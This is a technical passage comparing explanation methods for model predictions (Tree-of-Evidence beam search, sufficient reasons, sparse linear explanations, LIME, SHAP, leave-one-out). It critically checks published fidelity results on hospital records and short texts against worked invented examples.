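Exhaustive search tries every list of k units, so it always finds the best one by whatever measure the tester chose. The computation required grows quickly with the number of units. For each patient, 24 hours and 20 report chunks give 13,244 lists of three and 1,086,008 lists of five.

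Edin and colleagues rank units with beam search, a compromise between greedy addition and exhaustive search. Like greedy addition, it adds one unit at a time, but it keeps the best B partial lists at each step instead of one. With B = 2, the search on the second model keeps F and either D or E after the first step, so it reaches the pair D and E at the second step. For 44 units, k = 5 and B = 8, it evaluates at most 1,372 lists.

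Beam search can still miss a good combination. D and E add nothing individually, so if eight other units each help slightly, a beam of eight would drop both at the first step.

### The Tree-of-Evidence algorithm

Tree-of-Evidence, the method of Nnamdi and colleagues, is a beam search with B = 8. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its probability and decision.
2. Take all 24 hours and up to 20 report chunks as candidates. A small trained network, the selector, decides which chunks to consider if there are more.
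3. Extend every list in the beam by each unused candidate, and run the model on each new list.
4. Score the new lists and keep the best eight.
5. Stop when the best list passes two thresholds, both set at 0.9, or after ten steps.

In the notation used for the fidelity measures, the score of a list S is

$$\text{score}(S)=s(S)+\lambda\bigl(1-|p-p(S)|\bigr)-\mu|S|$$

The first term is the model's confidence in its original class when it is given only the list. The second rewards closeness to the original probability, and the third penalizes each unit. Nnamdi and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05.

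For the first invented patient, A alone scores 0.70 + 0.80 − 0.05 = 1.45 and C alone scores 0.85. The pair A and C scores 0.90 + 1 − 0.10 = 1.80, while A and B together score 1.40. The search therefore returns A and C, or the equivalent pair B and C.

With λ = 1, the formula doesn't penalize a list for making the model overconfident, meaning more confident than it is on the full input. If the full-input probability is 0.70, a list that gives 0.70 scores 0.70 + 1, and a list that gives 0.95 scores 0.95 + 0.75. Both total 1.70 before the per-unit penalty. Nnamdi and colleagues say that the second term makes the search match the full model's calibration, but at this setting it only cancels the extra score the first term gives overconfident lists. A λ above 1 would penalize those lists, but the paper reports results only for λ = 0 and λ = 1.

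The penalty per unit also has no effect on the result. All lists in the beam have the same length at each step, so the penalty lowers their scores equally, and the algorithm never goes back to a shorter list. In one of the paper's cases, a patient had a full-input probability of 0.861, and eight hours of measurements brought the confidence to 0.840. The search then added two report chunks, and the confidence fell to 0.833. The search returned this ten-unit list, although it scores 1.31 by the formula and the eight-unit list scores 1.42.

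The search continued because 0.840 was below the threshold of 0.9. It would have continued even if the list had reproduced this patient's 0.861 exactly. Nnamdi and colleagues present the added report, which describes fluid in the lungs, as useful clinical context for the prediction. It may well be useful to a doctor, but adding it moved the output slightly further from the model's prediction.

To check how much the beam search misses, they compared it with exhaustive search at k = 1 and k = 3 on their main dataset, and AUROC differed by less than 0.001. The k = 1 result is weak evidence because a beam search tries every candidate at its first step anyway. AUROC is also an indirect test, since it isn't the score that both searches were maximizing. Beam search could not have beaten exhaustive search on that score, yet its AUROC was slightly higher. On a dataset of software faults, its AUROC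 was 0.007 lower.

### Sufficient reasons

All these searches judge a list by blanking out the rest of the record. Formal work uses the term "sufficient reason" for a list that keeps the decision whatever values the other features take. A probabilistic version, which Koriche and colleagues use to keep lists short, allows some exceptions and measures how common they are:

$$\text{relevance error}(S)=\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[d(f(z))\neq d(f(x))\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\bigr]$$

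The relevance error of a list of features is the probability that a random record z that matches the explained record x on those features gets a different decision from x. A tester can either fix the list's length k and look for the list with the lowest relevance error, or fix an acceptable error and look for the shortest list that stays within it.

In the first invented model, A is a sufficient reason, so its relevance error is zero. C has an error of 0.25 if A and B are each present half the time, since a record with C is low-risk only when both are missing. If A and B are each present 73 per cent of the time, the error falls to 0.07. When C is the only unit present, the model returns "low risk", so the blanking test rejects C as a one-unit explanation. The probabilistic test might still accept it, depending on the distribution 𝒟. Anyone reporting a low relevance error therefore has to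 state how the other features were drawn.

Anchors, a 2018 method by the creators of LIME, is a practical version of this idea. According to Koriche and colleagues, it extends a rule until the estimated share of matching inputs that get the same decision passes a threshold. It uses beam search and doesn't limit the rule's length. The threshold is always reachable, because a rule that lists every feature matches only the original input.

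### Sparse linear explanations that match the prediction

To show the direction and size of each effect as well, Koriche and colleagues search for a linear function with at most k non-zero weights. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and scale the model's output to lie between −1 and 1. For an input x, they choose the weights w that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z-f(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x=f(x),\quad \|w\|_0\le k$$

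‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. The first constraint, called anchoring, requires the weights to add up exactly to the model's output for x. It would rule out the LIME surrogate that gave the invented patient a "probability" of 1.025. Anchoring amounts to applying SHAP's local accuracy requirement to the short list itself.

Koriche and colleagues minimize what they call the "fidelity error", which measures how well the linear function fits the model around x. "Fit error" describes this better and avoids confusion with the gap between p and p(S).

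Anchoring alone doesn't show that the listed features matter, because any single feature can satisfy it by receiving a weight equal to the whole prediction. The fit error distinguishes good lists from bad ones.

The constant term counts towards the budget k, so an explanation with k = 5 may name only four features. The features are yes-or-no indicators, not columns of the original table. In the experiments, each numerical column with more than four values becomes four indicators, one for each range, so two of the five weights might concern the same column.

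Both solvers work on a sample of records near x and the model's outputs for them. The first, a mixed-integer program, gives each feature an on-off switch, allows at most k switches to be on, and forces a feature's weight to zero when its switch is off. General-purpose optimization software can then find the best solution for that sample and prove that it is optimal. The second, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the whole prediction in the constant term. In each iteration, it adjusts all the weights to reduce the fit error, then moves to the nearest set that satisfies both constraints.

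The mixed-integer solver proved its answer optimal on every test with up to 69 indicators, but on only two of the 60 tests with 149 or more. The second solver took about a tenth of a second at every size and gave almost equally good fits. The second solver's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. At k = 5 and σ = 1, a setting explained below, it allows a fit error about 500 times the smallest possible.

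**From fit to relevance.** Users care about relevance error, which is much harder to compute than fit error. Koriche and colleagues prove that a small fit error guarantees a small relevance error. Their proof needs a particular neighbourhood of x, in which each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)) and otherwise flips. It has three steps:

1. Consider only the records z for which the linear function gives the same value as for x. Because of anchoring, that value is f(x). On these records, the relevance error and the fit error therefore measure the same differences.
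2. The relevance error averages these differences over the matching records alone. It can't exceed the total fit error divided by the probability of drawing a matching record.
3. A record certainly matches if all the listed features keep their values, which has a probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

Together these give

$$\text{relevance error}\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^{k}\times\text{fit error}$$

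| σ | Chance that a feature flips | Factor at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 |

At σ = 1, a fit error of 0.15, about average for the classification datasets, guarantees only that the relevance error is below 0.72. The measured errors were much lower. Raising σ tightens the bound but weakens the claim, because the neighbourhood then contains little except near-copies of x.

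The bound also holds in only one direction. For the first invented patient's yes-or-no decision, with k = 1 and σ = 1, unit A alone has a relevance error of zero but a fit error of 0.20, because the linear function is wrong whenever A is missing and B is present. A constant that always predicts "high risk" has a fit error of 0.07. The solver would therefore choose the constant, which includes no evidence, over A, which guarantees the decision.

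Another limitation is that the features flip independently, so a flipped record may place a person in two income ranges at once, or in none. Such out-of-distribution inputs also cause problems for removal tests. Koriche and colleagues leave more realistic neighbourhoods to future work.

### What the hardness results mean

Finding the list with the lowest relevance error is hard because there are many possible lists, and for each one the tester has to work out how many of the matching records get the same decision. With 100 yes-or-no features outside the list, there are about 10³⁰ matching records.

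Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the best sparse linear explanation for a neural network is NP^PP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as deciding, for a formula with many true-or-false variables, whether some of the variables can be set so that most settings of the rest make the formula true. Computer scientists don't expect any method to solve all such problems in a reasonable time. Koriche and colleagues cite earlier work that proves the same for lists of features without weights. Even for a single decision tree, finding a list close to the shortest possible length is hard in the worst case.

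These hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case. A tester can estimate a given list's relevance error to within about three percentage points by drawing 1,000 random records that match the list. Judging a list by blanking out everything else avoids the counting problem, because it takes one run of the model. With 24 hours and k = 5, exhaustive search is then slow but possible. The hardness results are a good reason to distrust any claim of a provably best explanation for a large neural network, but an auditor can still check a particular list.

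### Searches that optimize their own test

The second term of the Tree-of-Evidence score is 1 minus the patient's fidelity error. Nnamdi and colleagues also use fidelity error as their main measure for comparing the method with others, so some of its advantage comes from optimizing the measure it is judged by. Removing the term doubled the error at k = 5 to 0.080, almost the same as the 0.081 from taking the units with the highest selector scores. Searching over combinations of units therefore barely improved fidelity unless the score included fidelity error.

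This circularity is harmless if the claim is only that a particular list reproduces a particular probability. Anyone can check that by running the model on the list, regardless of how the list was found. It matters when a low error is taken to show that the search is better at finding the evidence the model uses.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, challenge this objection. They call common fidelity measures solvable because computing them requires only the input, the explanation and the model's outputs, so a search can look for the explanation with the best score. They ask why anyone who accepts such a measure as the definition of a good explanation would use LIME and then measure the result, when a search could find a better-scoring explanation directly. Someone who distrusts the explanation found by the search may really distrust the measure.

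They tested this on short film reviews with a beam search that maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over all list lengths. The search beat LIME and SHAP on that target, as expected. They then checked whether it had merely exploited the measure. It was generally competitive on four other measures, and it stayed ahead on its target after they shuffled its rankings with random noise. They conclude that their results "largely dispel every concern".

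Both checks still rely on the model's outputs for reviews with words deleted. If those outputs are misleading, all the measures may be wrong together. For example, replacing missing values with zero made C alone appear to reproduce the invented patient's 0.90, so at k = 1 a search using zeros would choose C with a fidelity error of zero. Testing the list again with hospital averages would expose the mistake.

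Tree-of-Evidence could be vulnerable to this because it sets unselected hours to zero, but its prediction networks were trained only on inputs that included every hour and report chunk.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate a related weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They exploited the difference between ordinary and reduced inputs to greatly improve a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They also inflated scores on EVAL-X, which was designed to resist selections that encode the label, with a simple method that encodes the label. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower version of the problem. Even a valid measure may become less valid as developers build new methods to score well on it, because the evidence for its validity came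 from methods built for other purposes.

An independent check needs information that the search did not use. In their third test, Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to the reviews and inserted words or sentences that gave the label away, so a model could do well only by using the insertions. The search ran without information about which words they had inserted. When the insertions were single words, both the search and LIME found all of them.

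When whole sentences were inserted into only one class, an average of 92 per cent of the words the search ranked highest were inserted ones, compared with 84 per cent for LIME. When both classes had insertions, the figures were 67 per cent for the search and 72 per cent for LIME. Zhou and Shah explain that in the first case, deleting the inserted sentence makes a review look like one from the other class, so the search's target matches what the model learned. Overall, the search was about as good as LIME at finding the planted evidence, although its advantage on the target measure was much larger.

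An auditor can't plant evidence in a finished model, but can test the chosen list with an absence operator that the search didn't use, or estimate the list's relevance error on sampled records. A developer can also retrain the model with planted evidence. Nnamdi and colleagues did this with a misleading feature, and found that the search then needed 4.5 times as much evidence to meet its thresholds. They don't report whether the search's lists pointed to the planted feature, which is the result needed to answer the charge of circularity.

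## How the methods compare when few units are shown

A search that minimizes fidelity error should find lists of units with lower error than the lists LIME or SHAP produce. But the difference could be small when readers see only a few units, or disappear with different data or a different measure.

In an early comparison from 2021, Hase and colleagues tested four search methods against LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients on six text-classification datasets. Only Parallel Local Search, which improves many lists at once through small changes, consistently beat random search, which tries random lists and keeps the best one. Its lead over the second-best method reached 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness, so the benefit of searching already depended heavily on the measure.

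### Hospital records at one, five and ten units

Nnamdi and colleagues compared methods at fixed small budgets on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They used 74,829 intensive-care stays by adults with at least 24 hours of data, and kept 11,179 of these for testing. The main task was to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, which happened in 11.5 per cent of stays. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

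In the table, "search" refers to Tree-of-Evidence. LIME and SHAP list their k highest-scoring hourly windows and report chunks. The values are averages over the seeds, with the standard deviation after each fidelity error. The full model's AUROC is 0.806.

| k | Method | AUROC | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LIME | 0.564 | 0.229 ± 0.022 |
| 1 | SHAP | 0.764 | 0.123 ± 0.006 |
| 1 | Search | 0.783 | 0.096 ± 0.005 |
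| 5 | LIME | 0.695 | 0.171 ± 0.016 |
| 5 | SHAP | 0.801 | 0.039 ± 0.002 |
| 5 | Search | 0.800 | 0.040 ± 0.003 |
| 10 | LIME | 0.743 | 0.126 ± 0.011 |
| 10 | SHAP | 0.802 | 0.024 ± 0.002 |
| 10 | Search | 0.803 | 0.035 ± 0.002 |

The full model's AUROC is 0.306 higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One unit chosen by the search preserves 92 per cent of that advantage, compared with 86 per cent for SHAP and 21 per cent for LIME. But one unit here can hold a lot of evidence, such as a whole hour of measurements. A limit of one unit would be much stricter if the units were single measurements or words.

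The search has clearly the lowest fidelity error at k = 1, ties with SHAP at k = 5 and has a higher error than SHAP at k = 10. The gaps at k = 1 and k = 10 are several times the standard deviations, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain the reversal. Nnamdi and colleagues claim in their main text that the search has the lowest fidelity error at every budget, but their table contradicts this. In an appendix caption that covers all four outcomes they predict, they acknowledge that SHAP's error is lower at larger budgets. They also write that SHAP's error at k = 1 is 22 per cent higher than the search's. It is 28 per cent higher, while the search's error is 22 per cent lower than SHAP's.

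SHAP may overtake the search because the search does not penalize overconfident lists. With ten units there are probably many such lists, and the search does not favor accurate lists over them. Rerunning the search with a heavier weight on matching the probability would test this explanation.

### What searching adds to ranking

The same experiment includes plain ranking, which takes the k units with the highest scores from the trained selector. These are the fidelity errors of the two approaches:

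| k | Search | Plain ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| 12 | 0.033 | 0.086 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.085 |
| 24 | 0.025 | 0.046 |

Plain ranking gets slightly worse as the number of units shown rises from three to twelve, so showing more evidence doesn't always bring the output closer to the model's prediction. The search improves at every step, but it needs about 24 units to reach the error that SHAP achieves with ten.

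In the table, the gap between searching over combinations and plain ranking widens from about 0.01 at k = 1 to 0.05 at k = 16 and narrows only after that. This is nearly the opposite of what Nnamdi and colleagues conclude, which is that the search matters most when the budget is small and that the gap narrows as the budget grows. At k = 1 there are no combinations to search, so the search's lead over SHAP comes from testing units directly, which an auditor could do for any model with one run per unit.

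Their figures for plain ranking at k = 1 also conflict. In one passage its error is 0.158, so the search reduces the error by 39 per cent. In another passage and in the appendix it is 0.107, which makes the reduction 11 per cent. The appendix figure is safer to use because it comes with a standard deviation and belongs to a complete series.

### Saliency and LIME in the hospital study

Saliency, which here ranks units by the size of input times gradient, appears only as a curve. According to the caption, the search's error at small budgets is more than 50 per cent lower than that of both saliency and plain ranking. But the printed numbers for plain ranking give reductions of 11 per cent at k = 1, 40 per cent at k = 3 and 50 per cent at k = 5, so the caption is too imprecise to use for calculating saliency's error.

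In the invented model, saliency scores both blood-pressure units at zero because each makes the other redundant. Neighbouring hours of an intensive-care record often repeat each other in the same way, so a poor result for saliency would not be surprising, though this doesn't show how badly it did.

LIME's results are harder to explain, because its ten-unit lists have a higher error than the search's single units. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP both fit a linear model to outputs on reduced inputs, so such a large difference between them may come from the settings. Nnamdi and colleagues don't report LIME's kernel width or how many times LIME and SHAP could run the model. Fitting a linear model to 44 units from too few samples would produce noisy scores, and a noisy ranking does the most damage when only one unit is shown. The table is good evidence that this implementation of LIME did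 badly, but weak evidence about LIME in general.

The query budgets may also have been unequal. The search adds only about 13 milliseconds per patient, even with its 1,372 lists at k = 5, because it processes the report text once and reuses the result. Without the corresponding numbers for LIME and SHAP, it is unclear how much of the difference a larger query budget would remove.

### What the hospital results leave open

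No figures support the abstract's claim of higher decision agreement, and the fidelity error only loosely limits how far individual probabilities move. With an average error of 0.040, at most 20 per cent of patients can have a probability that is off by 0.20 or more. For the search's single-unit lists, the limit is 48 per cent. The true shares may be much lower.

Plain ranking does better than the search on dependence. At k = 5, removing the five units it lists lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.111 for the search. The study has no such figures for LIME or SHAP, so it can't show whether SHAP's five units matter more or less to the prediction than the search's five.

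Even at k = 1, the model also receives the X-ray and electrocardiogram findings, but two results suggest that these don't explain the high AUROCs. The network that processes the reports receives them too, but its predictions alone had an AUROC of only 0.559. With the same findings and a single unit selected by LIME, the AUROC was 0.564. The findings could still affect the fidelity error. Testing the model with an empty list would measure this effect, but the tables include neither that test nor the random selection that Nnamdi and colleagues name as their lower bound.

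The small errors at k = 5 may not carry over to other hospitals. For the other three MIMIC-IV outcomes (a long stay, death in intensive care, and death after the first 24 hours), the search's error at k = 5 was between 0.031 and 0.042. It was 0.124 on eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals, and 0.106 on a dataset of software faults. Both of the latter figures come from a single seed, with no LIME or SHAP results for comparison. SHAP's tie with the search at five units has therefore been shown only on one hospital's records.

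Nnamdi and colleagues also asked a language model to choose the important hours. It picked 4.9 hours on average, and the search picked 5.0. The average overlap, defined as the number of hours on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.125. Two random lists of five hours out of 24 would have an expected overlap of 0.126, so the language model's choices agreed with the search no better than chance, although the paper calls the agreement modest. They didn't test whether the predictor gives the same output on the language model's hours, so the overlap doesn't show which list is more faithful.

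### Words in short texts

Delaunay compared four methods on text: leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP, and KernelSHAP computed on log-odds. The main test used the same small classifier and 100 inputs as the comparison of deletion and masking. Each question had two versions, one with three options (such as "immediate", "urgent" or "non-urgent") and one with a yes-or-no answer.

The table gives sufficiency under deletion:

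| Task | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Log-odds SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.287 | 0.528 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.220 | 0.343 |
| Triage notes, three options | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 | −0.053 | 0.393 |
| Triage notes, yes or no | 0.013 | −0.096 | −0.108 | −0.124 | 0.366 |

Every method does far better than random selection. LIME also performs similarly to KernelSHAP. The gap between them was much larger in the hospital study, so this result strengthens the suspicion that LIME's settings caused that gap.

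Delaunay writes that LIME and both versions of SHAP consistently beat leave-one-out on this test. The table supports this only for the triage notes. On sentence pairs, leave-one-out beats LIME and log-odds SHAP for both versions of the question, and only KernelSHAP beats it. Leave-one-out also needs far fewer model runs, with 56 for a 55-word note compared with up to 512 for KernelSHAP.

Log-odds SHAP has the lowest sufficiency on the yes-or-no triage question, at −0.124, but a value near zero is better if the list is meant to reproduce the displayed probability. Leave-one-out is closest to zero, at 0.013, though rises and falls may cancel out in this average.

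KernelSHAP does better than LIME when the test keeps only their top words, with lower sufficiency in all four rows of the table. When the test removes those words instead, LIME does better, with comprehensiveness 0.005 to 0.033 higher in all four rows. Leave-one-out has the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods in every row.

This pattern depends on using deletion as the absence operator. When mask symbols replace the hidden words, LIME and KernelSHAP each do better in two of the four comparisons on both measures. If an auditor used a single test to choose between them, the choice would depend partly on which test it was.

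The preference for log-odds SHAP similarly depends on the scale. Across four models, its lists removed significantly more evidence than KernelSHAP's when Delaunay measured the loss in log-odds (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). The two methods did not differ significantly when the loss was measured in probability (p = 0.61). Patients and customers see a probability, so the probability result is the relevant one for testing whether the evidence accounts for the displayed number.

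These scores are averages over five list lengths, the longest being half the words, so they don't show which method is best at k = 3.

The methods differ on one triage note when only two words are shown. The note describes a woman who has been seizing for over five minutes and has a blood pressure of 68/40, and either finding is enough for an immediate response. LIME and both versions of SHAP rank "seizing" and "emergency" highest. "Emergency" comes from the sentence saying she arrived at the emergency department. Leave-one-out ranks "seizing" and "40" highest.

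Delaunay uses this note to show that leave-one-out underestimates the second finding while the other methods recover both. The scores fit that description, since leave-one-out gives "40" only 0.05 and "seizing" 0.20. At k = 2, however, only leave-one-out lists a unit from each finding. The other methods reach the second finding at k = 3, with "clammy". A reader would struggle to interpret "40" on its own, so the coarser unit "68/40" would make the leave-one-out list far more useful.

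### Planted rules with one, two or three words

Delaunay's planted rules, under which the classifier should answer "immediate" when certain code words appear, also allow a test with a short list and a known right answer. The list contains as many words as there are code words that matter, and the score is the share of listed words that are among those code words. The results cover only cases in which the model followed the rule.

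| Planted rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Log-odds SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| one code word, plus a decoy | 24 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| both of two code words needed | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| either of two code words enough | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| any of three code words enough | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |

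The methods perform almost equally until the evidence becomes redundant. Leave-one-out then performs badly because removing one piece of evidence has little effect when another piece supplies the same information, which is also why it gives A and B zero in the invented model.

LIME's drop to 57 per cent probably has a similar cause. Suppose any one of g code words raises the probability from 0 to 1, and a sampler keeps each word independently with probability q. The LIME coefficient of each code word is then

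$$(1-q)^{g-1}$$

because a word makes a difference only when all the other code words are absent. Its Shapley value is 1/g. With three code words and q = 0.8, the LIME coefficient is 0.04 and the Shapley value is 0.33. Sampling noise can easily lift an irrelevant word above 0.04. LIME's sampler in the audit was not this simple, but its kernel also gives more weight to nearly complete texts.

This test scores methods on finding every code word, which is harder than finding enough words to reproduce the decision. Under the rule with two interchangeable words, a list with one code word and one irrelevant word would still keep the answer "immediate". Accordingly, the insertion areas differ little across the four methods, ranging from 0.921 to 0.927. The deletion areas, where lower is better, range from 0.077 for both versions of SHAP to 0.277 for leave-one-out. SHAP's advantage on redundant evidence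 therefore matters to someone who wants to know which words to delete, but hardly matters to someone who only wants enough words to reproduce the decision.

The 128 cases pool four models and two versions of each question, so many are near-repeats. The rules are also much more clear-cut than anything in a real record. The methods ranked differently on prompt injections, which are messages written to make a chatbot break its instructions. For one nine-billion-parameter classifier, known command words such as "ignore" or "instructions" made up 33 per cent of leave-one-out's top words, 23 per cent of log-odds SHAP's and 9 per cent of KernelSHAP's. Nobody planted these words as the cause of the classification, so the percentages measure agreement with human expectations more than fidelity. Still, they give reason to doubt that SHAP's perfect scores on code words are typical.

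The audit includes no gradient methods. Delaunay points out that commercial versions of these classifiers return only probabilities, so outsiders can't compute their gradients. That is a good practical reason to concentrate on methods that need only outputs, but it means the audit can't make up for the saliency results the hospital study didn't print.

### Sparse linear explanations against LIME

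Koriche and colleagues compared their two solvers for sparse linear explanations with LIME and with MAPLE, an earlier method that fits a local linear model with the help of tree ensembles. They used classification and regression tasks with tabular data, and varied the budget k, the size of the neighbourhood around the explained record, and the number of sampled records.

MAPLE consistently used more than k features, so it can't be compared with the other methods at a fixed budget. LIME stayed within the budget, but its surrogate's output systematically differed from the model's for the record being explained. Both solvers match the model's output for that record by construction, and both had a lower relevance error than LIME in every variation. The two solvers' relevance errors rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

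LIME sometimes had the lower fit error, however. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the fact that LIME's surrogate doesn't have to match the model's prediction for the record being explained. In the invented example, with the eight subsets weighted equally, LIME's surrogate has a mean squared error of 0.0156, but it predicts 1.025 for the full record, where the model predicts 0.90. The best linear surrogate that predicts exactly 0.90 for the full record gives A and B about 0.19 each and C about 0.14. Its mean squared error is 0.0195, which is 25 per cent higher, because matching the full record's prediction worsens the fit to the other subsets.

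The better explanation depends on its use. Someone explaining a particular loan decision will probably care more about getting that applicant's prediction right than about a slightly better average fit. The comparison has the same weakness as the hospital study, in that each method is judged favorably by the error it was designed to reduce. The solvers have lower relevance error, and LIME can have lower fit error. The result also doesn't show how the explanations perform when a tester blanks out the unlisted features.

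The theoretical guarantee for the mixed-integer solver also requires a large query budget. A guaranteed result within 0.1 for five weights among 100 features requires about 2.9 million sampled records, though Koriche and colleagues report that much smaller samples are enough in practice.

### Orderings that recur and orderings that don't

On text, tables and hospital records, methods that optimize a measure directly usually beat LIME on that measure. Hase and colleagues found this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as did Zhou and Shah, and the same held for fidelity error and relevance error in the hospital and sparse-linear studies. The advantage over SHAP is less reliable. In the hospital study, it had disappeared by the time five units were shown, and by ten SHAP did better.

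The position of SHAP relative to LIME varies much more. SHAP was far ahead on the hospital records, slightly ahead or behind on ordinary text depending on the measure, and far ahead when any one of three code words was enough. Redundancy plausibly explains the last result and perhaps part of the first. An auditor could check for redundancy by removing units in pairs and seeing whether the joint effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Where it is, leave-one-out and a narrow LIME kernel may miss evidence the prediction depends on.

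Attribution methods don't beat random selection on every kind of data. Their lead was large for text under both absence operators, but it disappeared on breast scans when Poolpol and colleagues blacked out the patches. That study included gradient methods, but it measured curves rather than lists of one or five patches, so we can't tell from it how saliency ranks at a small k.

The choice of model can also affect the score more than the choice of method. In a smaller test on 24 inputs, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.392 to 0.592 across four classifiers, while log-odds SHAP's score stayed within 0.026 of KernelSHAP's on each classifier. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, as the work on AOPC showed, but the two methods' scores on the same model are.

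Published rankings are therefore a poor guide to which method will give the best short list for a new model. Once several methods have produced lists of the same length, an auditor can test each list by running the model once with the rest of the record hidden. The auditor can do this for every patient and report each method's fidelity error for the number of units shown.

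## Missing counter-evidence and unstable lists

Fidelity error measures how far a short list moves the probability, but not the direction. Lists of the highest-scoring units often make the model look more confident than it is, because they omit evidence against the prediction, which gets low or negative scores. The list can also change between runs or settings even when the model stays the same.

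### A list that keeps the decision but not the probability

Suppose the first invented patient's record also holds a reassuring sign, D, such as normal urine output, which lowers the probability by 0.15 whenever it is present. (This D has nothing to do with the digoxin prescription in the second invented model.) The full-input prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.75. At k = 3 the possible lists are:

| List | Probability from the list | Decision | Fidelity error |
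|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | kept | 0.15 |
| A, C, D, or B, C, D | 0.75 | kept | 0 |
| A, B, D | 0.55 | kept | 0.20 |

Decision agreement is 100 per cent whichever list the software displays. But a doctor who sees A, B and C beside a risk of 0.75 can't tell that anything in the record counts against the alarm.

The Shapley values are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C and −0.15 for D, so SHAP's top three are A, B and C whether the software ranks by signed or absolute score. Saliency happens to do better here. Its scores are 0, 0, 0.20 and −0.15, so ranking by absolute value selects C, D and one of the blood-pressure units, which reproduces 0.75 exactly. Ranking by signed score would leave out D, as SHAP does.

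Reserving one place on the list for opposing evidence can make the list worse. Adding D to the two strongest supporting units, A and B, gives 0.55, which is further from 0.75 than the original list was. The Tree-of-Evidence search doesn't solve the problem either. With λ = 1, it doesn't penalize overconfident lists, so it gives the lists A, B, C and A, C, D the same score.

Short lists can also understate the probability, because they leave out supporting evidence too. At k = 1, A alone gives 0.70, slightly less than the full record. The risk of overstatement is greatest when the list has room for nearly all the supporting evidence and none of the opposing evidence. Omitting a single word can also overstate the probability. Jethani and colleagues imagine a discharge summary that includes "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", a patient with a 55 per cent chance of returning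 to hospital may appear to have an 80 per cent chance.

### True labels and predicted classes

Jethani and colleagues call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class being explained. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are all class-dependent, so someone has to choose the class, and that choice determines what kind of error can follow. A researcher testing a method on old records may use the true outcome, but a hospital explaining a new alarm has only the predicted class.

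Suppose 100 patients have the same record of A, B, C and D, and 75 of them die, as the model predicts. If SHAP explains the true outcome, those who died get the list A, B, C. For the survivors, every score changes sign, so D comes first, followed by C and then A or B. The table shows the probability the model gives to the actual outcome and the average of its logarithm, where closer to zero is better.

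| What the model receives | The 75 who died | The 25 who survived | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| full record | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| list chosen for the true outcome | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.43 |
| list chosen for the predicted class | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.65 |

In the second row, three units appear to predict death better than the whole record does, although they contain no extra medical information. The improvement comes from label leakage, because the method used the outcome when it chose the list. This leakage would inflate the method's score in any test that rates lists by how well they predict.

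Jethani and colleagues prove three results about such cases:

- **Lemma 1.** A class-dependent method that uses the true label can select units that predict the label better, on average, than all the units together.
- **Lemma 2.** A method that doesn't use the true label can't do this. The result covers methods that explain the predicted class, because the predicted class is itself calculated from the input.
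- **Lemma 3.** A method that explains the predicted class can still make that class look likelier than it is for a particular input.

The lemmas concern the true probability of the outcome given the selected units, while the table uses the invented model's outputs, but the pattern is the same. In the last row, the lists predict worse than the full record on average, as in Lemma 2, but they raise the predicted risk from 0.75 to 0.90 for every patient, which is the overconfidence described in Lemma 3.

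Lemmas 1 and 3 only prove that such cases exist. They don't show how common this fault is in real explanations, or how large it typically is. Lemma 3 is the relevant one for a list shown with a new prediction, since nobody knows the outcome yet.

Class-dependent scores have legitimate uses. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist designing such a molecule needs to know which parts favour that outcome, and has little use for a balanced account. For people who want to understand a prediction, they suggest reading the explanations for every class, though they admit this may be an unrealistic amount of work. In the invented case, also explaining "survives" would reveal D, but the reader would then have six places to study instead of three.

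### SHAP-KL and its clinical tests

Jethani and colleagues also propose scoring units by how well they preserve the whole distribution of probabilities, and call methods of this kind distribution-aware. Their main example, SHAP-KL, gives a set of units S the value

$$v_x(S)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\bigr)$$

and then divides this value among the units with Shapley's formula. Here p comes from an evaluation model trained on random masks. The value is zero when S reproduces the full-input probabilities, and it is negative when S makes a class look either too likely or too unlikely. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a network to produce the scores in one pass.

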